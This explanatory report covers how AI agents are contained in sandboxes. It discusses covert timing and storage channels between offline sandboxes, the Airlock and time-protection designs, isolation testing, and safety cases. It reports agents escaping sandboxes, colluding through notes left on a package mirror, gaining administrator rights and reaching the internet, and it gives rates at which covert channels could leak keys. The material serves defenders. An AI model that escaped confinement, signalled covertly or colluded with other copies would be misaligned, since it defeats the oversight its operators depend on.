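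2. A tool receives nothing from the agent except the input to the call, which is fixed when the call starts.
3. What happens while the tool runs depends only on the world and the record as they stand, the tool's internal state and that input. It does not depend on what the agent is computing.

The invented company's build server breaks requirement 1, because the agent's files can make it do things that no tool call specified. A tool that reads its settings from a file the agent can edit breaks requirement 2. OpenShell's supervisor opens each connection itself to avoid a similar problem. A tool breaks requirement 3 if its behaviour depends on how heavily the agent uses a processor they share.

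When the condition holds, a builder can study each tool without any agent present. Write Eᵅ(i, s, s′) if a tool that starts with input i in state s can reach state s′ while agent α is running, and E•(i, s, s′) if it can do so with all the agent's processes stopped. Then, for every agent α,

Eᵅ(i, s, s′) ⇒ E•(i, s, s′).

This holds because deleting the agent's steps from any possible history of a tool call leaves a possible history of the tool running alone. Under requirement 1, those steps changed nothing that matters, and under requirement 3, everything else could have happened without them. So anything a builder has shown to be impossible for the tool alone is also impossible with an agent present, even a hostile one.

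This argument fails if the agent can also pay merchants directly from the account, because the Airlock's record will then include money that has already been spent. The builder could instead assume that any payment might happen during any call, but then no call could be proved to stay within the budget. The Airlock would refuse every call, and the agent could still overspend by paying merchants directly. The agent doesn't need to be isolated from every service, though. It can keep direct access to a service if the builder has accounted for everything it could do there and none of it breaks the rules.

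Ciliberto and colleagues suggest meeting the condition with a container or small virtual machine that has no network route, except to the model provider if the contract allows it. That exception is safe only if the provider only returns text. If the provider also runs connectors for the model, the agent can use them to act on the outside world without the Airlock checking anything. The mathematics assumes the condition holds, so it can't establish whether a particular sandbox meets it.

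The condition also limits only what the agent can do, not what it can learn. An Airlock could offer a search tool that returns any page on the web and still satisfy all three requirements. For an agent to be unable to perceive a network, events on the network must also have no effect on what the model reads. The invented company's agent would come close after the changes described above, because the documentation and the ticket would not change once the run began. The network could then influence what the model reads only through the connection to the model, for example when an outage at the provider delays a reply or puts an error message in the prompt.

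## Hardware that sandboxes share

Suppose the software company has taken its bug-fixing agent offline and runs the agent's microVM on a server with 40 others. None has a network card, and no tool or file connects them. But they take turns on the same processor, so each can affect how fast the others run. A program could use that effect as a covert channel, which passes information through something not meant to carry it.

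### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller. In his example, a customer gives private data to a program that somebody else owns. Wrong results are evidence that the program did its job badly, but the customer will generally never find out if it leaks the data to its owner.

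Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with the obvious ones. The service could remember the data until the service's owner next calls it, write them to a file, or send a message. Less obviously, it could encode data in its bill, because the owner gets a copy. File locks stop one program from writing a file while another reads it, so the service could also signal by locking files, which the owner's program can detect. Finally, it could vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program could observe the system slowing down. This channel is noisy, but Lampson points out that a suitable code will get information through it as long as the effect isn't zero.

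He used the word "covert" only for channels like the load on the system and counted files and locks as storage channels. Security engineers now usually call both kinds covert channels. In a storage channel, one program changes something that another can read later, such as a file or a lock. In a timing channel, one program changes how long something takes and another measures it, so the receiver needs some kind of clock. The notes that OpenAI's agents left on the package mirror went through a storage channel.

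Lampson's strictest remedy forbids a confined program to call any other program. He considers this impractical because a program needs the operating system even to read a disk or wait for its turn on the processor. A milder rule lets the program call others that are either trusted or confined themselves, which is close to OpenAI's ban on transitive internet access. For the bill and the load, he proposes that the customer decide in advance what the program may put into them. The operating system would enforce that decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk activity. This can use a lot of computing resources, so he suggests limiting the channel's speed instead if the customer can accept some leakage.

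### What two offline sandboxes have in common

A sandbox with no network interface can still share a processor, disk or host with other sandboxes. A processor keeps recently used data in caches, which are small and much faster than main memory. When two programs share a cache, one program's data can push out the other's, and the second program runs a little slower. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) traces timing channels like this one to competition for hardware with limited capacity or bandwidth. The competition affects only a program's speed, not its results, so ordinary software can ignore it.

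Disks and host services can carry signals too. Two sandboxes that use one disk wait in the same queue, so a busy one delays the other. A host program that supplies files to both may keep a count, a lock or a cache that one sandbox can change and the other can observe. Two microVMs have separate kernels and can't read each other's memory, but these channels don't require that access.

Engineers know how to deal with storage channels, at least in a small system. seL4 is a very small operating system kernel with a computer-checked mathematical proof that it enforces its access rules. The proof also rules out storage channels through any machine state that the kernel handles, but not through other state, as Ge and colleagues note. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the proof doesn't cover timing either, because the method doesn't represent time.

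### A channel needs someone at the other end

In October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that its agents had communicated between microVMs on shared hosts when asked to. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), OpenAI pointed the agents at a channel or gave them a protocol in most of the tests, and most of the channels were slow. The tests are good evidence that current agents can do this with help, but little evidence of how often an agent would try it unasked.

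An agent that can signal to a neighbouring sandbox still can't see the internet. For a web page to reach it this way, something in the other sandbox would have to fetch the page, convert it into signals using a code both ends share, and send them while the agent was listening. If every sandbox on the server is offline, none of them can fetch the page.

A side channel, by contrast, has an unwitting sender. The receiver infers something about a neighbour's normal work from how it affects the machine. Researchers have extracted encryption keys this way from programs on other processor cores, so an offline agent could in principle steal a neighbour's secret. It would still learn about the neighbour's work and not about the internet in general.

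Cooperation is more plausible among agents than among strangers' programs in a public cloud. A company that trains or tests a model may run thousands of copies of it at once, often on related tasks. The copies are likely to have similar ideas about how to signal each other, and they may have a reason to do so, because another copy may already have the answer. OpenAI's agents had already cooperated on the package mirror.

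A builder can use this to decide which sandboxes may share a server. If she keeps offline sandboxes on different machines from connected ones, a message between two offline agents can't directly reach the network. She only has to sort the work before assigning it, though she may end up with a few half-empty servers. Two offline agents could still exchange answers on a test, and a message could leave later in a file that one of them hands in as its work.

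Monitoring network traffic will not reveal timing signals sent through shared hardware, because they create no traffic. A monitor that reads commands is more likely to catch them, because the harness records every command and a program written to send or receive timing signals has few innocent uses. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring now includes checks for models that try to collaborate.

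### How much a slow channel can carry

The time needed to leak a secret is its size divided by the speed of the channel. At 1 bit a second, leaking a 256-bit encryption key takes a little over four minutes. Leaking a large model's weights, roughly a terabyte, takes about 32 years even at 1 kilobyte a second, which is 8,000 times faster.

The table gives times for a 2,000-character note, or 16,000 bits, at a few more speeds. The speed of 395 bits a second comes from a channel that Ge and colleagues measured on an unprotected system and did not try to optimise.

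| Speed | 256-bit key | 2,000-character note | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 43 minutes | 1.9 days | 2.5 million years |
| 1 bit a second | 4 minutes | 4.4 hours | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits a second | 2.6 seconds | 2.7 minutes | 2,500 years |
| 395 bits a second | 0.6 seconds | 41 seconds | 640 years |
| 1 kilobyte a second | 0.03 seconds | 2 seconds | 32 years |

Some channels are much faster than the ones in the table. Tom's Hardware mentions a 2017 demonstration of a channel between two virtual machines on Amazon's cloud that could carry a remote login session.

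The US Defense Department set thresholds for covert channels in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book. It classed rates above 100 bits a second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and considered rates below 1 bit a second acceptable in most settings. It also advised that systems be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds. To earn a B2 rating, a developer had to search for storage channels and measure or estimate the maximum speed of each. The stricter B3 rating extended the search to timing channels.

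These thresholds make sense for documents and databases, but they never protected keys. The standard American encryption key in 1985 had 56 bits, so an "acceptable" channel could leak one in under a minute. The thresholds also suit short sessions better than long agent runs. A channel that leaks 1 bit every 10 seconds carries about a kilobyte in a day, enough for several passwords and a description of what they open.

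Builders sometimes hope that noise from other work on the server will drown out a covert channel. It does slow the channel down. Suppose the sender transmits one bit per signal and the receiver misreads a fraction e of them, with errors in both directions equally likely. Information theory gives the most that a good code can deliver per signal, in bits:

C(e) = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

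With no errors, C is 1. If the receiver misreads 11% of the signals (e = 0.11), C is about 0.5. If it misreads 45%, which is close to guessing, C is still about 0.007. At that rate, a sender that makes 1,000 signals a second could deliver about 7 bits a second, and a 256-bit key would take 35 seconds. The channel closes completely only at e = 0.5, as Lampson's remark about effects that are not zero implies. So noise, like a limit on the number of requests, protects a large amount of data far better than a key. A builder can avoid the problem by keeping the key in a proxy on another server.

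### Separating the sandboxes

The simplest defence is to give each sandbox its own server. Sandboxes then share no processor, memory or local disk, although they may still use the same network storage. The operator also has to clear the server before the next sandbox starts, because anything one run leaves behind can be a storage channel to the next. The invented company would need 41 servers instead of one. Ge and colleagues say that cloud providers can't accept this as a general rule, because their business depends on using hardware as fully as possible. Separate servers may still be worth the money for a few runs with dangerous models.

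A cheaper measure is to stop sandboxes from sharing a processor core, the part that runs a program's instructions. Many processors let two programs use one core at the same moment, which is called hyperthreading. The two programs share so much of the core that software can't divide it between them, so the operator should turn hyperthreading off or let only programs from the same sandbox run on a core together. To prevent signals between programs that take turns on a core, the operator would also reserve each core for one sandbox throughout its run. This suits agents badly because they spend most of their time waiting for the model. In one set of tests described below, model calls took 77% of the time on an ordinary setup, and a reserved core would have been mostly idle during them.

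Sandboxes on separate cores usually still share the processor's largest cache, which the operator can partition. Some Intel processors can do this in hardware. An operating system can also do it by choosing which memory each sandbox gets, a technique called page colouring. It works because the address of a piece of data partly determines where in the cache the data can go. If a cache has size S, each piece of data can go in w places, and the operating system hands out memory in pages of size P, then the number of separate "colours" is

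S / (w × P).

One Arm processor that Ge and colleagues tested has a shared cache of 1 MiB with w = 16. With the usual 4 KiB pages, that makes 16 colours, so at most 16 sandboxes could have entirely separate shares. With 16 sandboxes, each would get a sixteenth of the cache and be limited to a sixteenth of the memory. The smallest data cache on their Intel chip, 32 KiB with w = 8, has only one colour, so page colouring can't divide it.

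Colouring also prevents sandboxes from sharing memory, even read-only memory. Many sandboxes start from the same image, and a host can save a lot of memory by keeping one copy of the identical parts. Ge and colleagues rule out this sharing because researchers have built side channels on shared read-only code.

None of these partitions covers the memory bus, the connection between the processor and main memory. When one core uses the bus heavily, the others slow down. Intel has a feature that limits each core's use of the bus, but the limits are approximate, and Ge and colleagues consider them insufficient to stop a covert channel. They conclude that strict confinement requires the machine to run only one group of programs at a time. On a server with many cores, any core the group has no work for would be idle.

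### Time protection

Operating systems keep programs out of one another's memory without the programs' help. Ge and colleagues argue that operating systems should control timing the same way, and call this time protection. They built it into an experimental version of seL4.

When the system starts, its first program sorts the free memory by colour into one pool for each group of programs. It makes a separate copy of the kernel in each pool, starts the group's programs there, and exits. The copies matter because programs can signal each other through a shared kernel's use of the cache. In one test, the researchers coloured only the programs' memory and left one shared kernel. The sender still passed the receiver 0.79 bits in each 2-millisecond round by making different system calls, which gives the table's 395 bits a second.

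Each time a core switches from one group to another, the kernel masks the old group's interrupts, which are signals from devices that need handling. It clears the caches and other records inside the core. It then loads the small amount of data that the kernel copies still share, so that this data is in the same state for whichever group runs next. Finally, it waits until a fixed time has passed. Without the wait, the duration of the switch would leak information, because clearing a cache takes longer when the previous program has altered more of the data in it.

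Clearing the small caches took 27 microseconds on the Intel chip and 45 on the Arm one in the worst case, which is less than half a percent of the time if the kernel changes groups every 10 milliseconds. Clearing every cache took 0.52 and 1.15 milliseconds, or about 5% and 12% of the time at the same interval, so time protection partitions the large caches instead. Clearing every cache would take longer on a server processor with far larger caches than the small chips tested.

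With full time protection, the leak through the kernel on the Intel chip fell from 0.79 bits a round to 0.0006. Ge and colleagues call anything below a thousandth of a bit closed or negligible, but at 500 rounds a second, 0.0006 bits a round is 0.3 bits a second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in about 14 minutes. The true leak may be smaller, since estimates from samples include noise. They put the noise in this test at no more than 0.0001 bits, though, so it probably doesn't explain the whole leak. A larger leak remained in the Intel chip's middle-sized cache, where time protection cut the leak from 2.7 bits a round to about 0.05.

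The remaining gaps come mostly from the hardware. A kernel can clear only what the processor gives it instructions to clear. The Intel chip had no instruction for clearing only its smallest caches, so the researchers had to fill them with other data, a method they describe as brittle and possibly incomplete. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* claims that a proof will be possible on hardware that follows a stated set of timing rules. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) set out to extend seL4's proofs to timing, and notes that processors at the time did not let the operating system fully close timing channels, even under the most restrictive policy.

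Most agents need Linux or something very like it, and Linux has no equivalent of time protection that a builder can simply turn on, so for sandbox builders today time protection is more a design to learn from than a product to install.

| Measure | What it closes | What can still carry signals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sandbox per server | Processor, memory and local disk | Network storage and services on other machines | A server for every sandbox |
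| Reserved cores | Caches and records inside a core | The shared cache, the memory bus and the disk | Cores that sit idle while the model works |
| Partitioned shared cache | Competition for that cache | The memory bus, the disk and anything inside a shared core | Less cache and memory for each sandbox |
| Time protection | Most channels through caches and the kernel | The memory bus, if other groups run at the same time, and state the kernel can't clear | A specialised kernel, and a short delay at every change of group |

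### Airlock and the host's services

The defences so far deal mainly with the processor. Sandboxes also share the host's software, which usually carries their files and network traffic. In *Airlock* (November 2026), Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues propose taking the host out of that path. Their system is separate from the virtual machine tool and the proof checker of the same name described earlier.

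Airlock gives each agent two virtual machines. The agent and its tools run in one, and the other, the Airlock machine, handles all of the agent's input and output. Each machine runs in a trusted execution environment, so the processor protects its memory from the other machine and from the host. The agent's machine can reach anything else only through two devices, one for files and one for connections. The Airlock machine serves both devices through memory that only the two machines can use.

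The system reuses OpenShell but moves its supervisor to the Airlock machine, which has its own network card. An agent that took over its machine's kernel would still have to send every request through the supervisor. The Airlock machine also records what the agent does and sends the records to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. An attacker who later took over the Airlock machine could tamper with only the last few seconds of records. New encrypted web connections wait until the ledger has accepted their record.

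Abdollahi and colleagues compared Airlock with ordinary OpenShell in a single virtual machine on 12 agent tasks, each run six times. The average task took 85.7 seconds without Airlock and 91.4 with it, an increase of 7%. Work on the local machine took 33% longer, but model calls took up most of the total time. Turning on the outside ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds, about 11% above ordinary OpenShell, mostly because each new connection waited about a quarter of a second.

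Some operations slowed down more. Transfers between the two machines were 51 to 70% slower than over a connection inside one machine, although very short messages were slightly faster. Reading and writing files slowed by at most 14%, except when the program required each small write to reach the disk before it continued, which reduced throughput by 35%.

These figures are rough. No processor with the Arm features that Airlock needs was on sale, so Abdollahi and colleagues imitated the features in software on a small development board. They expect real hardware to be faster. The agent also behaves a little differently in each run, which makes the comparison less precise. For example, the disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner with Airlock, even though their local work took 8% longer. The researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

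Airlock reduces the opportunities for covert channels but doesn't remove them. The agent's machine still hands control to the host when it uses certain settings of its virtual devices, and Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent colluding with the host could encode data in those operations or their timing. They also list the processor's internal state, its performance counters and competition for shared resources as possible channels. The host still decides when each machine runs. On current Arm designs it can also detect that one machine is signalling to the other, though not what they exchange, and hiding the signals will require a newer interrupt controller.

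An agent can exchange signals with the host through shared hardware only if something on the host cooperates, such as another agent that has already escaped there. An agent in a neighbouring machine is a more likely partner, and Airlock gives neither agent a private cache or memory bus. A builder who uses Airlock to control files and connections must therefore still decide which agents may run on the same processor.

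## Testing the isolation and stating how sure one can be

Even after a builder removes the network card, limits the tools and decides which sandboxes may share a processor, the machines may not match the plan. Anthropic's test machines at Irregular had internet access when both companies believed the machines were offline. One web request from inside would have shown the mistake.

To test isolation, the builder reads the settings in force, confirms that the sandbox started, makes forbidden and permitted requests from inside, and watches for those requests from outside. She repeats these steps whenever something changes.

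### The settings in force

A configuration file records the requested settings, which may differ from those the software applied. In Hawk at standard isolation, for example, if one part of a task is configured for internet access, every part gets it except those with network mode "none". A reviewer who reads only the settings for the agent's own part could therefore miss that the agent has internet access.

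METR therefore tells users to have Hawk produce the final settings and to check the lists of permitted domains and addresses there. But if Hawk's egress proxy serves the sandbox, the domain list is empty because the permitted hosts are in a separate policy for the proxy, so an empty domain list may mean either no access or access through the proxy.

METR also states that Hawk does not yet test the sandbox or check the settings automatically before a sensitive evaluation. It relies on how the isolation is built and on a person reading the final settings. People tend to read less carefully with repetition, so a builder with many runs should have the harness compare the final settings with an approved copy and stop the run from starting if they differ. On a virtual machine, the settings to compare are the options the hypervisor is running with, which the builder can read only from the host.

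### Failing open

A sandbox can fail to start because a program is missing or because it lacks a privilege it needs. Software fails open if it then runs the work without the sandbox, and fails closed if it does not run the work.

The sandbox for GitLab's Duo Agent Platform, which runs coding agents on a company's build machines, fails open by default. It needs Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime to be in the container image and able to create namespaces. If either condition isn't met, GitLab explains, the agent's job runs anyway and the log contains a warning. The allowlist doesn't apply, so the job can reach anything the build machine can reach. GitLab chose this so that work continues. But people have little reason to open the log of a job that finishes normally, so the warning may go unread for months.

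A newer setting makes the job fail instead. The owner of a group of projects can turn it on, and a single project can't turn it off. GitLab acknowledges a gap in the check. It looks for a command with the right name, but a project that uses its own image or setup script controls what that command does. An agent working on such a project could propose a change to the script, and a reviewer would have to notice it.

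GitLab also recommends a second restriction outside the job, such as a firewall on the build machine, which still applies when the sandbox is missing. OpenShell fails closed because the agent can't start until the supervisor has confirmed the boundary. A builder can test whether her sandbox fails closed by deliberately breaking it, for example by removing a program it needs, and seeing whether the work stops.

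### Requests from inside, a listener outside

A short program should send the test requests, rather than a model told to try its best. A model may decline or give up early, and the test then measures the model's behavior rather than the isolation. The program has to run under the same account as the agent's commands and through each of the harness's tools. Codex sandboxes only its own shell tool, so a test through that tool doesn't show whether the others are isolated.

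Testing permitted requests matters as much as testing forbidden ones, because if every request fails, the cause may be a faulty test program or an unrelated network outage rather than the sandbox. If the sandbox permits no destinations, the tester can first run the same program on a connected machine to show that it works.

The listener in the table is a server that the tester controls, outside the sandbox, which records every request it receives.

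| Request from inside | No network | Filtered network |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted web page | Fails | Succeeds |
| The listener, using the proxy settings | Fails | The proxy refuses it |
| The listener, ignoring the proxy settings | Fails | Fails, or the filter refuses it |
| The listener's numeric address, without a name lookup | Fails | The same |
| The listener, over UDP | Fails | The same |
| A made-up name under a domain the tester owns | Fails | Any answer, but the domain's server sees no query |
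| A service on the host or in a neighbouring sandbox | Fails | Only approved services answer |
| A file left on the package mirror for another sandbox | There is no mirror | The mirror refuses it |

The test in the third row would have exposed the weakness in AISI's sandbox, where the agent bypassed the proxy by connecting directly. The row on name lookups covers failures like OpenAI's on 20 September.

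The listener is necessary because an error message inside the sandbox doesn't show whether anything left. A firewall might let a request out but discard the reply, so the program reports a timeout even though the data has gone. Conversely, in the Hawk sandboxes where every port looks open, a test that counts accepted connections would report a breach where there was none. If each request carries its own random text, the tester can match it to the listener's record. She should also send the listener a request from a connected machine, because an empty record is evidence of isolation only if the listener works.

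Traffic logs can show destinations that the tester didn't think of. Hawk's proxy logs the method, host, path and result of the requests it forwards, but METR warns that this log can lose records, so a missing line is weak evidence that nothing happened. A recording of traffic on the host's network card is a second source that doesn't depend on the proxy. Neither will show signals sent through shared hardware.

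Any change to the setup can invalidate a test result. A newer or older kernel may enforce different Landlock rules, a move from Docker to Kubernetes can leave the network blocked rather than removed, and an operator's approval in OpenShell opens a host for as long as the sandbox exists. Agents got through OpenAI's rebuilt package mirror after about two days. A program can make the full set of test requests in perhaps a minute, so the simplest policy is to run them each time a sandbox starts.

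Monitoring during the run can catch what these tests miss. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a model within 15 minutes of it reaching the internet through a name-lookup fault, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the July incident with the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI knew what had happened in July when it expanded the system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. An alert after 15 minutes limits the damage, but by then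 the agent has been on the network and could have sent out a password.

### Red Hat's comparison of two layers

In July 2026 Red Hat tested three set-ups with the same coding agent, model and container image. The first used OpenShell, a policy sandbox, in an ordinary container, with a policy that allowed connections only to the model. The second used a microVM with no filter on its traffic. The third ran OpenShell inside the microVM.

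The first test was an attempted data leak. Red Hat assumed that a hidden instruction had already fooled the agent, and ran the resulting command without the model. The command tried to send the machine's settings, which can include login keys, to a listener. With the microVM alone, the listener received them. OpenShell refused the connection in both set-ups that included it.

In the second test, Red Hat used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to try to alter data outside the container. It then started a fresh container from the same image on the same machine and checked whether a marker file had changed there. The file had changed when OpenShell ran in an ordinary container, which shared the host's kernel, but not in either microVM set-up. Red Hat cleared the relevant memory between tests so that one result could not carry over to the next.

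The policy stopped an ordinary program from using an ordinary connection, the virtual machine stopped an attack on the kernel, and only the two together stopped both. The fresh container is the best part of the design, because an attack that appears to work from inside may have changed nothing outside its own container.

Red Hat sells the virtual machine layer and had already published an article arguing that customers need both products. For each product, it chose an attack that the product was never meant to stop, so the result was fairly predictable. Red Hat also chose to give the microVM an open network connection. With no network card and no other route out, a microVM would have stopped the leak by itself. The kernel attack failed in the microVM because of how the microVM receives its files, before the attack could test the hypervisor, so the test doesn't show how well the virtual machine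 would resist an attack aimed at it.

The test also used OpenShell's earlier design, with the supervisor on the same kernel as the agent. Moving the supervisor outside doesn't remove the weakness, because an agent in an ordinary container still shares the host's kernel.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an agent completes 300 test runs and none reaches the network. The earlier formula gives the probability of a clean record, (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the true probability of a breach in one run. To get an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, set this to 5% and solve:

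(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With no failures in 300 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Runs without a breach | Upper bound on the breach rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Establishing a bound of 0.01% takes about 30,000 runs. If each took two hours, 100 sandboxes running continuously would need 25 days. Showing the one-in-a-million rate calculated earlier would take 3 million clean runs, 300 times the 10,000 runs that the builder wanted to protect.

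One breach in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%, though by then the builder should be repairing the sandbox instead of recalculating.

If only three of the 300 agents tried to use the network and the sandbox stopped all three, the runs tested the sandbox only three times, which puts an upper bound of 63% on its failure rate. The full 300 runs are evidence about how often this model tries to use the network. This is why the requests in the earlier table come from a program that always tries.

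A tester can usually find out whether a path to the network exists with one request, but estimating how often an agent will find and use it requires counting breaches across test runs. In the incidents at Irregular, the internet connection was there the whole time, yet at the rate Anthropic found in its review, 300 ordinary test runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of containing even one breach.

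The bound applies only to the model and configuration that the builder tested. A new model may try more often or know more ways out. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) reports that in March 2026 researchers at Oxford and AISI tested models on 18 kinds of container weakness, with a virtual machine around each container in case a model escaped. The models exploited common configuration mistakes but solved none of the tasks that required attacking the kernel, and every escape relied on a known mistake or a published flaw. By late August, the security company Trail of Bits was reporting that GPT-5.6-Cyber could get out of an ordinary virtual machine. The tests differed, so they don't measure a trend, but the March result could not be assumed to hold for the August model.

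The bound can also stop holding when the builder changes nothing. The kernel flaw in Red Hat's test had been in Linux for nine years before anyone found it. A container could have passed every test in that time, but once the flaw was published, the attack worked on every unpatched machine.

### Arguments from structure

A builder can also use the sandbox's design as evidence of its isolation. Suppose its virtual machine has no network card, and its only devices are a disk that nothing else uses and a channel to the harness. A program inside can then reach a network only through the harness, through hardware the machine shares with others, or by exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor. If the harness passes only text to and from the model, and the machine shares no hardware, the program can reach a network only by exploiting such a flaw.

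Unlike a count, this argument covers runs that nobody has made and models that nobody has trained, much as Ciliberto and colleagues' result holds for every possible agent. But the argument is only as good as its premises. The builder can check the list of devices from the host in a few minutes. She can't check that the hypervisor has no flaws, but she can make flaws less likely by having it provide fewer devices. Tests are most useful for checking the premises she is least sure of.

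An error in such an argument also behaves differently from a random failure. Suppose the builder is 99% sure that she has found every path, and an agent would use an overlooked one in a tenth of its runs. Over 10,000 runs, there is a 1% chance that she missed a path, which would lead to about 1,000 breaches. A sandbox that fails at random in 0.1% of runs has the same average of 10 breaches, but at least one is almost certain. If a single breach is enough to do the harm, the structural argument gives much better protection. An overlooked path would probably also show up early, since at least one of the first 100 runs would almost certainly use it.

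TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, written by the head of Coder, which sells development environments, describes a scale for the strength of a sandbox's controls, from 0 for no enforcement to 4 for a structural limit. Proxy settings that a program can ignore score 1. Software that the program can't bypass but an operator can reconfigure scores 2. Kernel restrictions that nobody can lift once they are in place, such as seccomp filters, score 3. The scale is a good way to compare designs, but even a sandbox that scores 3 enforces nothing if it fails to start and the agent runs without it.

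A builder who has done all this could write: "On 5 October we ran this model in this configuration 300 times. No request reached our listener, which puts the breach rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The virtual machine has no network card, and its only devices are a disk and a channel to the harness. The harness calls a model over the internet. We did not test signals through shared hardware." Each of these sentences is specific enough for a reader to dispute, unlike "the agent is fully sandboxed".

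### Safety cases before training runs

Such a statement, expanded and with its evidence attached, is close to what engineers call a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces its use to safety-critical industries.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability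 brings unplanned behaviour.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for alignment training, containment and monitoring. They say developers should use versions of the model saved during training to repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, the surrounding infrastructure, the outer network boundary and every service the model could reach, including a web cache. The guidelines also call for storage that keeps agents' records from being altered, and for live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. They don't cover how models are used after training, inside or outside the company.

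The saved versions matter because a model changes constantly during training, so a bound from tests before the run no longer describes the model a week later. Repeating the attacks with recent versions keeps the evidence closer to the model in the sandbox, though always slightly behind it. A model that recognises a test might also hold back, and the guidelines suggest tracking this and setting a level at which training stops.

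By November, part of the proposal was in practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break out, or contact agents they are supposed to be separated from. OpenAI's own advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them, so the company that wants the run to go ahead still writes and judges the safety case. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the September guidelines would be enough but thinks that fully implementing them would be far ahead of current practice. That seems fair, particularly because they call for testing every reachable service, which would have covered the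 package mirror.

### Whether sandboxing is enough

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, discusses the dispute that the summer's incidents started. He describes his role as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. His account of the OpenAI incident includes evidence for both sides. Besides the missed warnings, he points out that when staff rebuilt the package mirror in July, they left a known, weeks-old flaw in its Linux kernel unpatched. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on a research cluster.

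The head of Coder argues in TechRadar that many sandboxes are badly built and therefore easy to leave, and that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome. Vendors stand to gain from this view, but the evidence for it is decent. Anthropic's incidents came from a misunderstanding about whether machines were online, and every escape in the Oxford and AISI tests used a known weakness.

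The other side can point out that the builders who made these mistakes were among the best funded in the world. Green notes that Anthropic and Google have had incidents too, and that OpenAI's agents were still getting out in September, after the company had tightened its controls. If sandboxing works only when nobody makes a mistake, it will sometimes fail in practice. The first side's best answer is that testing would have caught most of these mistakes. Sending a request from inside the sandbox would have revealed the connection at Irregular, and listing what the package mirror could reach would have revealed the route out of OpenAI's sandboxes.

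Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes Trail of Bits' conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a model with strong hacking skills because it has "simply too much attack surface". Even a display adds code that an agent can attack, so it makes sense to remove it and every other device the work doesn't need, but this has limits. In tests OpenAI described in October, its agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, and the company now writes that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

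Even if a sandbox holds perfectly, the agent can still do harm with what it has permission to use. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes an agent that handled gym reservations. Its operators had limited which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on, the same mistake as in the invented company's ticket connector. InfoQ adds that an agent, unlike ordinary software, can reason about how to exploit the services it is allowed to use. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes how an agent on a developer's laptop could alter a program in the project folder that the developer's editor later runs outside the sandbox.

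Companies are giving AI agents more access, although defenders of sandboxing can argue that builders should grant less when access is dangerous. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, 2026) splits the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely. Meanwhile, Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. If failures became ten times rarer and the possible damage a hundred times greater, the expected harm would still rise tenfold.

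The hardest case for sandboxing is probably one that Green describes in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Notes on OpenAI's package mirror changed the behavior of agents that read them. Green asks readers to imagine email or a workplace chat in place of the mirror, and personal assistants belonging to different people in place of the training runs. That combination has the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. Removing the shared service worked for the package mirror and works for training runs, but it is little use to the owner of a personal assistant, who bought it to read and answer messages from other people, some of whom will have assistants of their own.
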